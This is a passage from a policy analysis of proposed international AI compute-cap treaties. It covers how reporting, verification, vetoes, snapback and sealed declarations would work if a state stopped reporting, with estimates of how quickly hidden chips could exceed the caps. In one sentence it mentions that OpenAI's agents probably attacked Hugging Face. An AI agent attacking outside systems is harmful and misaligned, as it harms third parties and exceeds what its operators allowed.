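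On a close reading, a missed report alone does not justify force, because it is not evidence of an attempt to build superintelligence. But under Article II, AI development is presumed to be such an attempt if the technical body has not authorised it and it violates the "limits" in Article IV. That article contains both the ban above 10²⁴ FLOP and the approval rule above 10²², and the draft does not make clear whether "limits" covers both or only the ban. If it covers both, an unreported run slightly above 10²² FLOP would raise the presumption. The draft estimates that 16 H100s could complete such a run in about a week, and models of that size have so far appeared innocuous. If "limits" covers only the ban, the presumption starts at runs a hundred times larger.

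The legal basis for using force is also doubtful. Article XII relies on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training a model is one. The parties could agree not to object to strikes on each other, but they could not agree to this on behalf of countries outside the agreement, which Article XII also covers.

### No pause, and a costly exit

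The operating rules in Articles III to VII and the rules on disputes, force, reviews, amendment and withdrawal in Articles XI to XV do not let a party suspend monitoring on its own. The closest provisions are small exceptions that let a state report an emergency transfer of chips afterwards, allow less intrusive checks at military sites, and let the head of the technical body change the thresholds for thirty days if delay would be dangerous.

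Article XIV lets the Council amend the agreement by consensus, so the United States and China could agree to suspend monitoring but keep the cap. Other parties can only recommend amendments. Washington and Moscow similarly agreed to suspend inspections in March 2020 while keeping their own limits.

Under the Vienna Convention, if one party's material breach of a multilateral treaty radically changes every party's position, any other party may suspend its own duties, wholly or partly. The International Law Commission had disarmament treaties in mind when it drafted this rule. If China secretly trained a banned model, the United States could probably lawfully stop reporting, even though the draft treaty has no clause allowing it.

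A state must give 12 months' notice to leave the agreement, compared with three months for New START. During that year, it must hand over or disable all its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It can still be a target of Protective Actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues want to avoid a repeat of the North Korean case, in which the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and went on to build nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

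The severe consequences of leaving could make governments more likely to suspend reporting. A government with a serious grievance, or one that feared espionage during a crisis, would have no lawful way to pause its reports. It could comply fully, dismantle much of its AI industry or break the agreement, and many governments would probably break it.

### The American and Chinese vetoes

The Executive Council begins with two members, the United States and China, and needs consensus for any positive decision, including ordering a challenge inspection. The draft doesn't require a member under suspicion to recuse itself, so either country could block an inspection of itself while remaining legally bound by the cap. Inspectors would still have continuous access to declared facilities under Article VII, but a country could use its veto to keep them out of undeclared sites, where it would put a secret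 cluster.

The veto applies to more than inspections. Each Council member can overrule the technical body, presumably even when it concludes that the member's own chips must be turned off. Finding a party in violation of the agreement also seems to require consensus. If the United States or China stopped reporting, it would still be in breach, but the agreement's institutions could not establish the breach or respond to it.

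Article XII does not require the Council's permission before a state acts. It only provides for a review afterwards, in which each member could also block criticism of itself. In a dispute between the two main parties, every intermediate step that needs a Council decision could therefore fail. If they did, each government would have only the measures it was willing to take alone after the five days for clarification, from sanctions to sabotage or force.

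The United States and China would also learn more than other parties, because the technical body must pass them everything it receives, unfiltered. Other parties have no general right to the same information, though the body can share details when it thinks doing so would reduce the risk of human extinction. A French developer would have to submit its training code, which would go to the governments of its American and Chinese competitors, while France might learn little about those competitors. Because France would take on nearly all the exposure and get little of the assurance, it would have more reason than the United States or China to stop reporting.

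*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version published on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares' 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, handles both problems differently. Its council has 15 members, the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority can order a challenge inspection, so the five permanent members cannot block one on their own. The agency keeps information about declared training runs to itself unless it finds a violation, in which case every party receives enough information to judge for itself.

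That version is fairer, but the United States and China, the two countries it most needs, may be less willing to accept it. Neither is likely to let ten elected countries send inspectors to its military sites. Scher and colleagues expect the two to insist on checking each other themselves, so the vetoes and privileged access may be needed to get them to join. Both versions also let the inspected state reject particular inspectors, though lists agreed in advance would make that harder to abuse.

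### A looser treaty and a ban on undeclared runs

The cap and the reports are much easier to separate in the earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). It also proposes a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, with regulation starting at 10²¹ FLOP. Article II applies the limit to owning and using a model as well as training it, which makes compliance harder to check because a finished model is a file that people can copy.

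Article V requires states to report the amount and location of "large concentrations of advanced hardware" to "relevant international authorities", but the text does not define how large a concentration must be or name the authorities. It also leaves inspections and a verification agency to later negotiations. The cap could therefore take effect before anyone could check compliance, as the ban on biological weapons did.

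Under Miotti's draft treaty, a state that stopped declaring its chips would violate Article V but could still be complying with the compute limit in Article II. The International Court of Justice separated procedural duties from substantive ones in the same way in its Pulp Mills judgment. The draft's only remedy is negotiation or another peaceful method that the parties choose, with no deadline. A state can also withdraw on six months' notice and keep its chips.

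Daley's test case, an agreement on mutual warning, sets no upper limit on training. But neither the United States nor China could carry out a run above an agreed size unless it had declared the run and let monitors check it. Daley calls this a weaker bargain than a cap, but one that rivals might accept while both continue developing AI.

Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large clusters would keep records that they could not alter without leaving a trace. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and other evidence, and ask for access if the records did not match. A state that stopped reporting could comply only by also stopping its large training runs, and other states would struggle to tell whether the runs had stopped.

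| Proposal | Limit | Main reports | Could reports stop without breaching the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-cap treaty (2023) | 10²⁴ FLOP | Large concentrations of chips | Yes, the duties are separate |
| MIRI draft (November 2025) | 10²⁴ FLOP, and no undeclared cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Chip register every 90 days, and each run above 10²² FLOP | Not for new clusters or for runs above 10²² FLOP |
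| Version with a 15-member council | Same | Same | Same |
| Daley's test case (August 2026) | No large run unless declared and monitored | Each large run, in advance | Only if large runs stop too |

The two versions of the MIRI text differ on what happens after a state reports a training run. In the version with 15 council members, the run can go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period. In the November draft, the run cannot go ahead without the inspectors' approval. An American or Chinese inspector could therefore hold up another country's research indefinitely by staying away, without accusing it of anything.

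### From voluntary disclosure to a cap

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign their text soon. An appendix describes one possible way the United States and China might work up to it in stages, without recommending it.

In the first stage, the two countries would issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other essential systems. They would also publish limited figures on AI hardware and begin research on verification. In the second stage, they would set up secure channels between senior officials and notify each other before major training runs. Once a year, each would confidentially tell the other about its most consequential AI systems, including their capabilities, hardware and data centre locations. Only in the third stage would they negotiate the cap and test ways to check how chips are used.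 The full agreement would follow in the fourth stage. The last two stages concern making superintelligence safe enough to build.

The first two stages would set no limits, so either country could stop its voluntary reports without breaking one. These stages could therefore show whether reports are accurate and how much they reveal, while a failure would still do fairly little harm. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but it doesn't include the notices of training runs.

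Companies keep buying chips while governments prepare. Scher and colleagues warn that delay would let hardware spread more widely and give states time to build secret facilities. They discuss a similar problem with the chip register. States could declare data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and those above 10,000 in the next thirty. This would help inspectors with limited staff but give anyone cheating more time to hide smaller clusters.

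Governments might also split the draft into several treaties, as Scher and colleagues expect and as happened with nuclear weapons. If the cap and the chip register were in separate treaties, a state might withdraw from the register and remain bound by the cap. Article I's link between them would then survive only if each treaty made compliance with the other a condition.

### Should a missing report count as cheating?

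The main argument for tying reporting closely to limits is that the United States and China do not trust each other. Scher and colleagues argue that voluntary declarations would fail because each country would assume the other was hiding chips. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk given while the text was still being drafted, Scher (2025) made the ability to check other countries one of the main tests of any treaty. The draft he described was stricter than the later text, with a threshold of eight H100-equivalents.

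How long an AI pause can last also depends on the cost of monitoring. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a country that leads in AI and one that follows. The pause can last as long as the monitoring needed to deter a secret violation costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project needs less time to reach the frontier at which development paused, and the other country has less time to respond. In a worked example, cooperation can last through month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8, while verified safety research by both countries extends it to month 25.5.

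The exact number of months depends on the example's assumptions, but the general result is plausible. After Russia refused all inspections in August 2022, the United States took about five months to formally find it noncompliant. A country with many chips could finish a training run just over the cap long before a dispute of that length ended. If the other parties must wait for proof of a forbidden run, they may get it too late to matter, so there is a good case for acting on the missing report.

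The objection is that reports can go wrong for innocent reasons. Koopmanschap and Barten put the number of frontier AI chips in the world at 20.2 million. If registers listed the wrong location for one chip in a thousand, about 20,000 chips would be affected. Counting each as one H100-equivalent, those chips could make up more than 1,100 clusters of 17 that would appear to be undeclared. A government acting honestly may also need more than five days to answer. OpenAI took a week to establish that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, and a government would first have to get the facts from the company.

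Some states would also have good reasons to withhold information. Daley describes a cycle in which a state restricts access because it fears spying, its rival becomes more doubtful and demands more access, and the first state's fear of spying grows. Domestic opponents of an agreement can exploit the remaining doubt by insisting on a standard of proof that no inspector could meet. If each restriction also counts as a violation, each round of the cycle can lead to a formal accusation.

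The threat of force also discourages reporting. A register of data centres would show an attacker where to strike, and Scher and colleagues say one advantage of concentrating chips is that others could disable them more easily. A government that expected an attack would want to stop updating the register, which would make an attack more likely. Iran has already given the risk of attack as a reason for not accounting for its uranium.

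New START also offers some support for a looser connection between reporting and limits, because the State Department could accuse Russia of breaking the reporting rules in 2023 without accusing it of exceeding the cap. If a missing notification had counted as exceeding the cap, the department would have had to make an accusation it did not believe or ignore the treaty's wording. Keeping the two violations separate helped both countries keep their limits for three more years. But a few extra warheads would have changed little, whereas supporters of an AI cap fear that a single forbidden model could be catastrophic.

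Daley proposes agreeing in advance on graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. The November 2025 draft includes responses of different severity but does not match them to different breaches. The same Council would consider both a late register and a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips, and it could choose from the same list of responses for each. It could treat the late register leniently, but only if the United States and China agreed.

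## How long would a compute limit mean anything after reporting stopped?

A compute limit reassures other states only while they can tell, at least roughly, whether a state is complying. Once that state stopped reporting, the reassurance might last from a few days to about a year, depending mostly on how low the limit was. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP, which 10,000 AI chips can complete in about three days on reasonable assumptions. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, would take 100,000 chips about a month. Satellites and trade records would still show roughly how many chips the state had, but not what the chips were doing.

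### From chips to training time

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, give figures that imply a peak speed of about 990 × 10¹² operations a second for one H100. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that a training run uses 40 per cent of this. The time *t*, in seconds, that *N* chips need for a run of *C* operations is then:

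*t* = *C* / (*N* × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4)

By this calculation, 10,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 2.9 days, and 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most the draft treaty allows outside a monitored site, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, or four years if they ran at 50 per cent of their peak speed, as Scher and colleagues assume in their cost estimates.

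Real runs could take half as long, because the 990 figure is for calculations with 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that major laboratories now widely train with 8-bit numbers, which chips can usually process about twice as fast. Breakdowns, however, make runs longer. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Even so, on the 40 per cent assumption, a cluster of that size would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two days.

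A state that stopped reporting could break the limit using only chips it had already declared. If it had declared 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, it could complete the three-day run on 1 per cent of them, in one building. Other governments would still know where the chips were, but they could no longer check how the state used them.

### How a declared count goes out of date

Hidden chips would be more useful to a state that expected inspectors to return, or that feared spies at its known sites. The number it could hide depends on how quickly its stock was growing and how well outsiders could track that growth.

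Suppose the state with 1,000,000 declared chips adds 50,000 a month after it stops reporting, and outsiders can estimate the additions only to within 20 per cent. Up to 10,000 chips a month may go unaccounted for. That many chips are enough for the three-day run. After ten months, 100,000 could be unaccounted for, enough to complete 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6 times in a year. The 20 per cent error is about right for a well-documented case such as Google's own TPU chips, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* puts at almost 4 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 3.1 to 4.5 million. But most of the 90 per cent ranges in Epoch AI's sales data extend to about 50 per cent above the central estimate.

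The table applies these figures to the same starting stock. The last column assumes that the state starts training on its hidden chips immediately and adds more as they arrive.

| Growth, and possible undercount of new chips | Unaccounted for after one month | Time until 100,000 are unaccounted for | Time until a hidden run passes 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 a month, 20 per cent | 10,000 | 10 months | 4.4 months |
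| 2.6 times a year, 20 per cent | 17,000 | 5.1 months | 3.3 months |
| 2.6 times a year, 50 per cent | 41,000 | 2.3 months | 2.1 months |

A state could start a run at once and add chips as it hides them, rather than waiting until it has hidden 100,000. In the top row, it would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about two weeks and 10²⁶ FLOP in less than half the time it would take to collect all 100,000 chips. In practice, it would lose some time connecting new chips to the run.

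These are the most chips a state could hide without contradicting outside estimates, and most states would probably hide far fewer. The calculation also assumes that outsiders undercount every month. A state that was deliberately hiding chips would hide some every month, so the errors would mostly add up. If the errors were random, some would cancel out, and the top row would have about 32,000 unaccounted chips after ten months instead of 100,000. The growth rate is for the whole world, and export controls probably keep China's lower, so the top row may be a better guide to China than the bottom one.

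The declared figure could also be wrong from the start. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. If China left just a tenth of the central estimate out of its declaration, it would omit 66,000 H100-equivalents, more than the state in the top row could hide in six months.

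Careful analysts can overestimate the world's AI compute by 5 per cent even when no one is trying to deceive them. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the group found in April 2026 that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from a residual category, which had inflated its world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents.

After a long suspension, a fresh declaration would not repair the record, any more than it would for Iran's centrifuges.

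### What outsiders could still see

A large data centre is hard to conceal because it uses so much electricity and gives off so much heat. Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s, with their servers and network equipment, draw about 150 megawatts (MW). Koopmanschap and Barten work out how the outward signs fade as a site gets smaller. The table combines their findings with the training times above.

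| Chips at the site | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | A very large power supply and cooling system |
| 10,000 | 2.9 days | 10 months | Cooling plant unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 10 months | 80 years | A 12-metre container |

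Satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW, which is enough power for about 10,000 H100s. A building of roughly 2,000 square metres can hold that many chips, but it needs cooling towers, and only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program that searches satellite images for data centres. It found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones.

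A cap of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore be much easier to monitor from outside than a cap of 10²⁴, although it would allow far more powerful models. To break the higher cap within a year, a state would need a site big enough for satellites to find, or several smaller ones working together, whereas it could break the lower cap with the hardware in a shipping container in a car park.

Scher and Thiergart warn that several data centres with about 5,000 chips each could share a large training run. Twenty of them would match a 100,000-chip site, and each would draw only about 5 MW. They would have to exchange data over long distances, which makes training harder, but a state trying to avoid detection might accept that. This is partly why Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres.

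Electricity records can help identify data centres, which use power steadily day and night, while most businesses use much less after hours. But cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily, and the US government has identified 137 of them in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 MW. The records belong to power companies in the country under suspicion, so they might become unavailable when reporting stops.

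Construction is easier to follow. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI studied a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia from outside, using satellite images, a model of its cooling equipment and company disclosures. It estimated that the site had 170 MW of power for its computers and computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI judged one building to be operating in an August 2026 image because its structure was complete and some of its cooling-tower fans showed colour blurring, a sign that they were turning.

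The estimate of computing capacity depends on knowing which chips are in the building. Epoch AI thinks they are Huawei's Ascend chips. By Teague and colleagues' figures, the same 170 MW could instead run about 113,000 H100s, which would provide 40 per cent more capacity, and the building might look the same. Without inspectors to check the chips, an analyst would have to guess from what Huawei was known to make and what smugglers could supply.

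Chip shipments leave records in more than one country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But the larger figure came from Chinese customs. A government that wanted to hide chips could stop publishing such figures, and Malaysia's records alone would have looked normal.

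Legal sales are easier to count. For several years Nvidia sold chips to China that it had designed only for that market, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates those sales with more confidence than sales to China of earlier chips that Nvidia sold worldwide. Planned clusters are harder to count. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for existing Chinese clusters as a lower bound and left China out of a chart of planned clusters because it had too little information.

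Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million AI chips worldwide might remain unaccounted for after analysts had traced as many as they could to their owners. This sets only a very loose upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, since a million chips could complete 10²⁶ FLOP in three days. Intelligence agencies probably know more. The 10 MW limit rests on a single piece of public research. However, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret clusters of between 10,000 and 100,000 chips if a government was actively hiding its sites.

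### What the chips are doing

Spinning fans show that a data centre is running, but not whether it is training a forbidden model. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could show this if a well-resourced government tried to disguise it.

Baker and colleagues propose six ways to check what AI chips are doing. Three are technical: security features in the chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They treat satellite images only as a weaker supplement.

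A state that had suspended an agreement could disconnect the taps and sensors, withhold the chips' own records and refuse interviews. Other governments would then have only whistleblowers and spies to rely on. Either could expose a secret project, but they couldn't provide regular assurance that none existed. Small hidden sites are also harder for these sources to find, because fewer people work there or need to know what the sites are for.

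The technical methods would not be fully dependable even if the host country cooperated. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers have made much more progress. If a government suspended reporting today, some of the tools its rivals would lose are therefore ones that do not work yet.

### Nuclear inspectors had more time

New START required a full exchange of data twice a year. In six months, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could complete about sixty training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, one after another, each taking about three days. The draft AI treaty requires 12 months' notice for withdrawal, and in that time the same cluster could pass 10²⁶ FLOP. The draft also allows five days to answer a concern, which is longer than one of the 10²⁴ FLOP runs would take.

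Access within 24 hours would be quick enough to catch a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on a 10,000-chip cluster, which would be only about a third complete by then. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which Iran stopped applying in 2021, lets inspectors visit many kinds of site on a day's notice. But inspectors would need to know which building to visit, and a state that had suspended inspections would not let them in.

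Slow reports were tolerable under New START because a serious violation would also have been slow. Russia was one warhead below the limit, so it could have gone a few over very quickly. But to add hundreds, crews would have had to take warheads from storage and open missiles one at a time, which would probably have taken months for submarines and years for a whole force of land-based missiles. Bombers are faster to load, but extra weapons on a bomber did not count toward the treaty's total.

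An inspector who arrived six months late could still count any extra warheads that nobody had removed. A training run, however, leaves behind a model that a government can copy to a disk and store anywhere. By the time inspectors returned to the data centre, the chips might be doing ordinary work and the logs might be gone. The state would still have the model, and destroying one copy would not prove that there were no others.

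### How soon would a breach matter?

Breaking the lower cap would not by itself put a state ahead of anyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that two models anyone can download, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, used about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A government that broke the treaty by secretly training a model with 10²⁴ FLOP might end up with nothing better than these free models.

A hidden training run that rivalled the strongest models would take much longer. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A cluster of 10,000 chips would need four years to do that much computation, and 100,000 chips would need almost five months. The state that adds 10,000 hidden chips a month would get there about ten months after it stopped reporting. Under the American standard of militarily significant violations, outsiders might therefore have most of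 a year before a violation, rather than three days. They would have less time if the state had been hiding chips before the suspension or used its declared ones.

Hiding a site of that size would also be difficult, as Teague and colleagues found when they considered putting 100,000 chips on the seabed. Power and cooling would be manageable, but people have to reseat network plugs and clean optical fibres by hand throughout a large training run, which they couldn't do inside a sealed steel capsule. A state could install many spare connections instead, but that would take a lot of money and time.

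Building the underwater site would also attract attention. It would need pressure hulls like those of full-sized submarines, which only 14 to 17 countries can build. Perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and most of them carry transponders that outsiders can track. But once the capsules were in place, heat sensors would probably not find them except in shallow, calm water. Teague and colleagues think a state would be more likely to use an underground site or a disguised factory, which would be easier to maintain.

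The best time to detect these projects is during construction. If a state finished building before it suspended its reports, its rivals would have to search old satellite images for what they had missed. If it started building afterwards, its rivals would have months to notice, and the decay of the declared count would matter less than the table suggests, because chips are of little use without a building and a power supply.

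Better algorithms would weaken a fixed cap even if every state kept reporting. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, then after a little over three years a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow a model as capable as one that needed 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

If governments lowered the threshold to keep up, they would have to look for smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Tracking new chips from the factory and monitoring known data centres would hold up better, but monitoring depends on the host's cooperation, which a suspension would end.

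The draft treaty bans large training runs, and it tries to slow this erosion by also banning research into better training methods. Inspectors would check compliance partly by interviewing researchers. A state that stopped cooperating would end those interviews too, so it could improve its algorithms while outsiders lost track of how many chips it had. Better algorithms would make each hidden chip more useful for training than outsiders' estimates assumed.

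## How could an AI agreement be written to withstand a suspension of reporting?

An AI agreement would probably survive a suspension of reporting best if its cap stayed in force, a few duties could never lapse, and the state that stopped reporting had to keep sealed records for inspectors to open later. The other parties would also need ways to respond without giving up the cap. No arms control treaty combines all these features, though most of them have some precedent.

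### Ending the limits when reports stop

Under a linkage clause, the limits lapse if a party fails to report for a set number of days. The other party can then exceed them without first proving a material breach, which general treaty law would otherwise require.

The closest precedent is the London Naval Treaty of 1936, in which Britain, the United States and France limited battleships to 35,000 tons. The treaty let them build bigger ships if a country outside it did so. In February 1938 the three governments asked Japan, which had walked out of the treaty talks, whether it was building battleships above the limit, and Japan refused to say. They treated the refusal as grounds for using the clause, and in June they raised the limit to 45,000 tons. Japan was in fact already building the Yamato, of about 64,000 tons.

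Linking the cap to reporting favours whichever party would mind losing the cap less. If one country wants the cap mainly to restrain its rival, the rival can threaten to stop reporting whenever it wants a concession. Linkage also gives a dissatisfied state an easier way out. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state that leaves must give a year's notice and surrender its large clusters. With a 30-day linkage clause, it could stop sending reports and be free of the cap after 30 days.

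Drafters could prevent this by releasing only the other party from the cap when a state stops reporting. That state would still be bound by a cap its rival could ignore, and few governments would accept that for long.

### Keeping the limits and a minimum of reporting

A treaty could state expressly that its limits are severable from its reporting duties, so that the limits stay in force even if reporting stops. It would let a party suspend most reporting for a limited time and list the duties that no party may suspend.

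The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (1966), a human rights treaty, lets a government suspend some rights in an emergency that threatens the life of the nation. The government must tell the other parties which rights it has suspended and why, and it can never suspend others, such as the ban on torture. A similar clause in an AI treaty would let a government with a serious grievance lawfully pause reporting, which the November 2025 draft does not provide for.

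The duties that parties may not suspend should be ones that still work when relations are bad. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) separates methods that need little or no access from those that need the other state's approval. Satellites and other remote monitoring are in the first group, so one duty could be not to interfere with them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that arms control treaties from SALT I to New START prohibited such interference. Another duty could be to give advance notice of the largest permitted training runs, modeled on the notice of missile launches that Russia promised to keep giving after it suspended New START.

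Such a minimum can't prove compliance, since nobody could check the notices without access to the data centres. But it might help others judge why a government suspended reporting. If the government keeps giving notice of large runs and leaves its data centres open to satellites, it probably suspended reporting over some other dispute, not to hide a violation. That explanation is less plausible if it starts building roofs over its cooling towers, which would block the satellites' view.

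Separating reporting from limits favors the state that suspends reporting, because it discloses less while its rival stays bound. A closed country gains most, since an open rival has little to withhold in return.

### Putting verification in a separate agreement

The Non-Proliferation Treaty's separate inspection agreements differ from state to state. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) lists several kinds. Most states without nuclear weapons have a comprehensive agreement. The five recognised nuclear powers have voluntary offer agreements, under which they choose which civilian facilities to open to inspection. States with very little nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends most of the usual inspection procedures.

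An AI agreement could vary the burden in the same way, with light duties for countries that own few chips. Krawec's equivalent of a nuclear inventory is a confidential report to a central body on a data centre's chips, servers, memory, networking and cooling equipment. She rates its feasibility as low for now because no international body has the power to demand it.

The main advantage of separating verification from the cap is that governments could rewrite the technical rules, or fall out with the inspectors, without reopening the cap. But a state can accept the cap and then delay inspections. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 but had no safeguards agreement in force until April 1992, although the treaty allows only eighteen months. In an AI agreement, the United States and China might also ask for voluntary offers, as the nuclear powers did, which would let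 them choose which facilities to open to inspection. Inspectors could then lack full access in the two countries where it matters most, even if they had it everywhere else.

### Responses that nobody can veto

Most treaties require a decision before anything happens to a violator, which allows the violator or its friends to block it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed this for UN sanctions. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), by an independent organisation that follows the Council, sets out the procedure, known as snapback:

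1. A participant in the deal that believed Iran was in "significant non-performance" could take the matter to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to settle it.
2. If that failed, the participant could notify the Security Council, which started a 30-day clock.
3. If no member proposed a resolution to continue sanctions relief within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one and put it to a vote.
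4. If the Council did not adopt the resolution by day 30, the old sanctions returned automatically.

Russia could normally have vetoed new sanctions. But this vote was on whether to keep the sanctions off, so Iran's supporters needed nine votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France.

Britain, France and Germany sent their notification on 28 August 2025, basing their case partly on missing information. They said Iran had more than 40 times the enriched uranium that the deal allowed, could not account for its most enriched material, and had cut back the monitoring on which the IAEA relied. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran restored access, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September the resolution to continue sanctions relief failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for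 a six-month extension failed a week later by the same margin. Six sanctions resolutions came back into force on 28 September, according to Britain's statement in a United Nations transcript.

Russia and China deny that this happened. At the second vote Russia's representative said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. Russia argued that the Europeans had skipped the first stage, which they had begun in January 2020 and then suspended. Iran argued that the Europeans had broken their promises under the deal and so lost the right to use snapback. According to Security Council Report in June 2026, Russia, China and Iran held that the Council's consideration of Iran's nuclear programme had ended for good in October 2025, when the 2015 resolution was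 due to expire.

The dispute has weakened the sanctions in practice. In March 2026 Russia and China tried to stop the Council from discussing the committee that should oversee the sanctions, and lost by 11 votes to 2, according to The Express Tribune (2026). But the committee still had no chair or panel of experts in September 2026, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Snapback removed the veto over the decision to restore sanctions, but carrying them out still requires cooperation.

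Bringing back UN sanctions didn't restore the missing information either. Iran said it would suspend its new agreement on inspections, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. The sanctions also had to be restored all together or not at all, which may be one reason the Europeans waited for years, until the power to restore them was about to expire.

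A similar rule would help with Scher and colleagues' draft, which lets the United States and China each block findings against themselves. If a country failed to submit its register, a fixed series of responses could begin unless the United States and China both agreed to stop it. The country might first receive a formal request for an explanation and lose the right to receive others' reports, and later face a halt to chip sales. The trigger would have to be a fact nobody could dispute, such as a report missing its deadline, unlike "significant non-performance", which left far more to argue about.

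Even a clear trigger can lead to punishment for an honest mistake. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement will collapse if every technical fault counts as a violation, and that deterrence weakens if a cheat can always blame a fault. It recommends a series of agreed steps, each requiring more disclosure, that ends in a finding of error or malice. An open refusal to report is easier to classify than a strange sensor reading, because the government has already said the refusal is deliberate.

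### Sealed declarations

A state that will not show its records now might agree to commit to their contents, so that inspectors can check them later. A cryptographic commitment does this without revealing the records. The state writes its chip register as a computer file and adds a long random number. A public formula, called a hash function, turns the file into a short string of characters, and the state gives its rival only this string.

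When the state resumes reporting, it hands over the file and the random number, and the rival applies the same formula. If anyone has altered even one serial number, the strings won't match. Before the handover, the rival can't work backwards from the string to the file, and the random number stops it from guessing likely registers and testing each one.

Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed a system of this kind for nuclear declarations in 2019. A country such as North Korea would commit to a complete list of its sites at the start and reveal them one by one as negotiations advanced. No arms control treaty appears to use such a system. The closest real example was Iran's 2021 arrangement to keep its camera recordings under seal.

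Some of Iran's recordings under that arrangement went missing, and a commitment held in Vienna, being only a string of characters, would not have restored them. To preserve the data, a state could instead store an encrypted copy of the whole file abroad and keep the key. It would then have to trust that nobody could steal the key or break the encryption in the decades ahead.

A commitment also can't prove that the file was true or complete when the state sealed it. If the register left out a hidden cluster, the strings will still match when the state opens the register. And a commitment can't make the state open the file.

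Inspectors can check some of the records' contents by repeating the work recorded. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), a scheme for auditing the training of commercial models, the system records hashes of the model at intervals. An auditor later loads a saved version, checks it against its hash, reruns the next stretch of training and compares the results, allowing for small numerical differences. The equipment that makes the records could also keep running during a suspension. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes fingerprinting the data that passes between a data centre and the outside world. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a system that combines network taps with repeated computation on machines that each side supplies for itself, so neither has to trust the other's chips.

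Suppose a state sends one such string a day for each data centre. If it unplugs the equipment, its rival will notice the gap within a day. When reporting resumes, inspectors choose which days to open. If a forbidden run took three days out of 60, and opening a falsified day always exposed it, inspectors who opened ten days at random would have a 43 per cent chance of catching the run. With 30 days the chance would be 88 per cent. Opening all 60 would make detection certain, but would also reveal two months of ordinary research.

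The state that holds the records gains some leverage, because it can ask for something in return for opening them. Its rival gains more than it would from receiving no information, but only if the state eventually resumes reporting.

### Chips that need a licence

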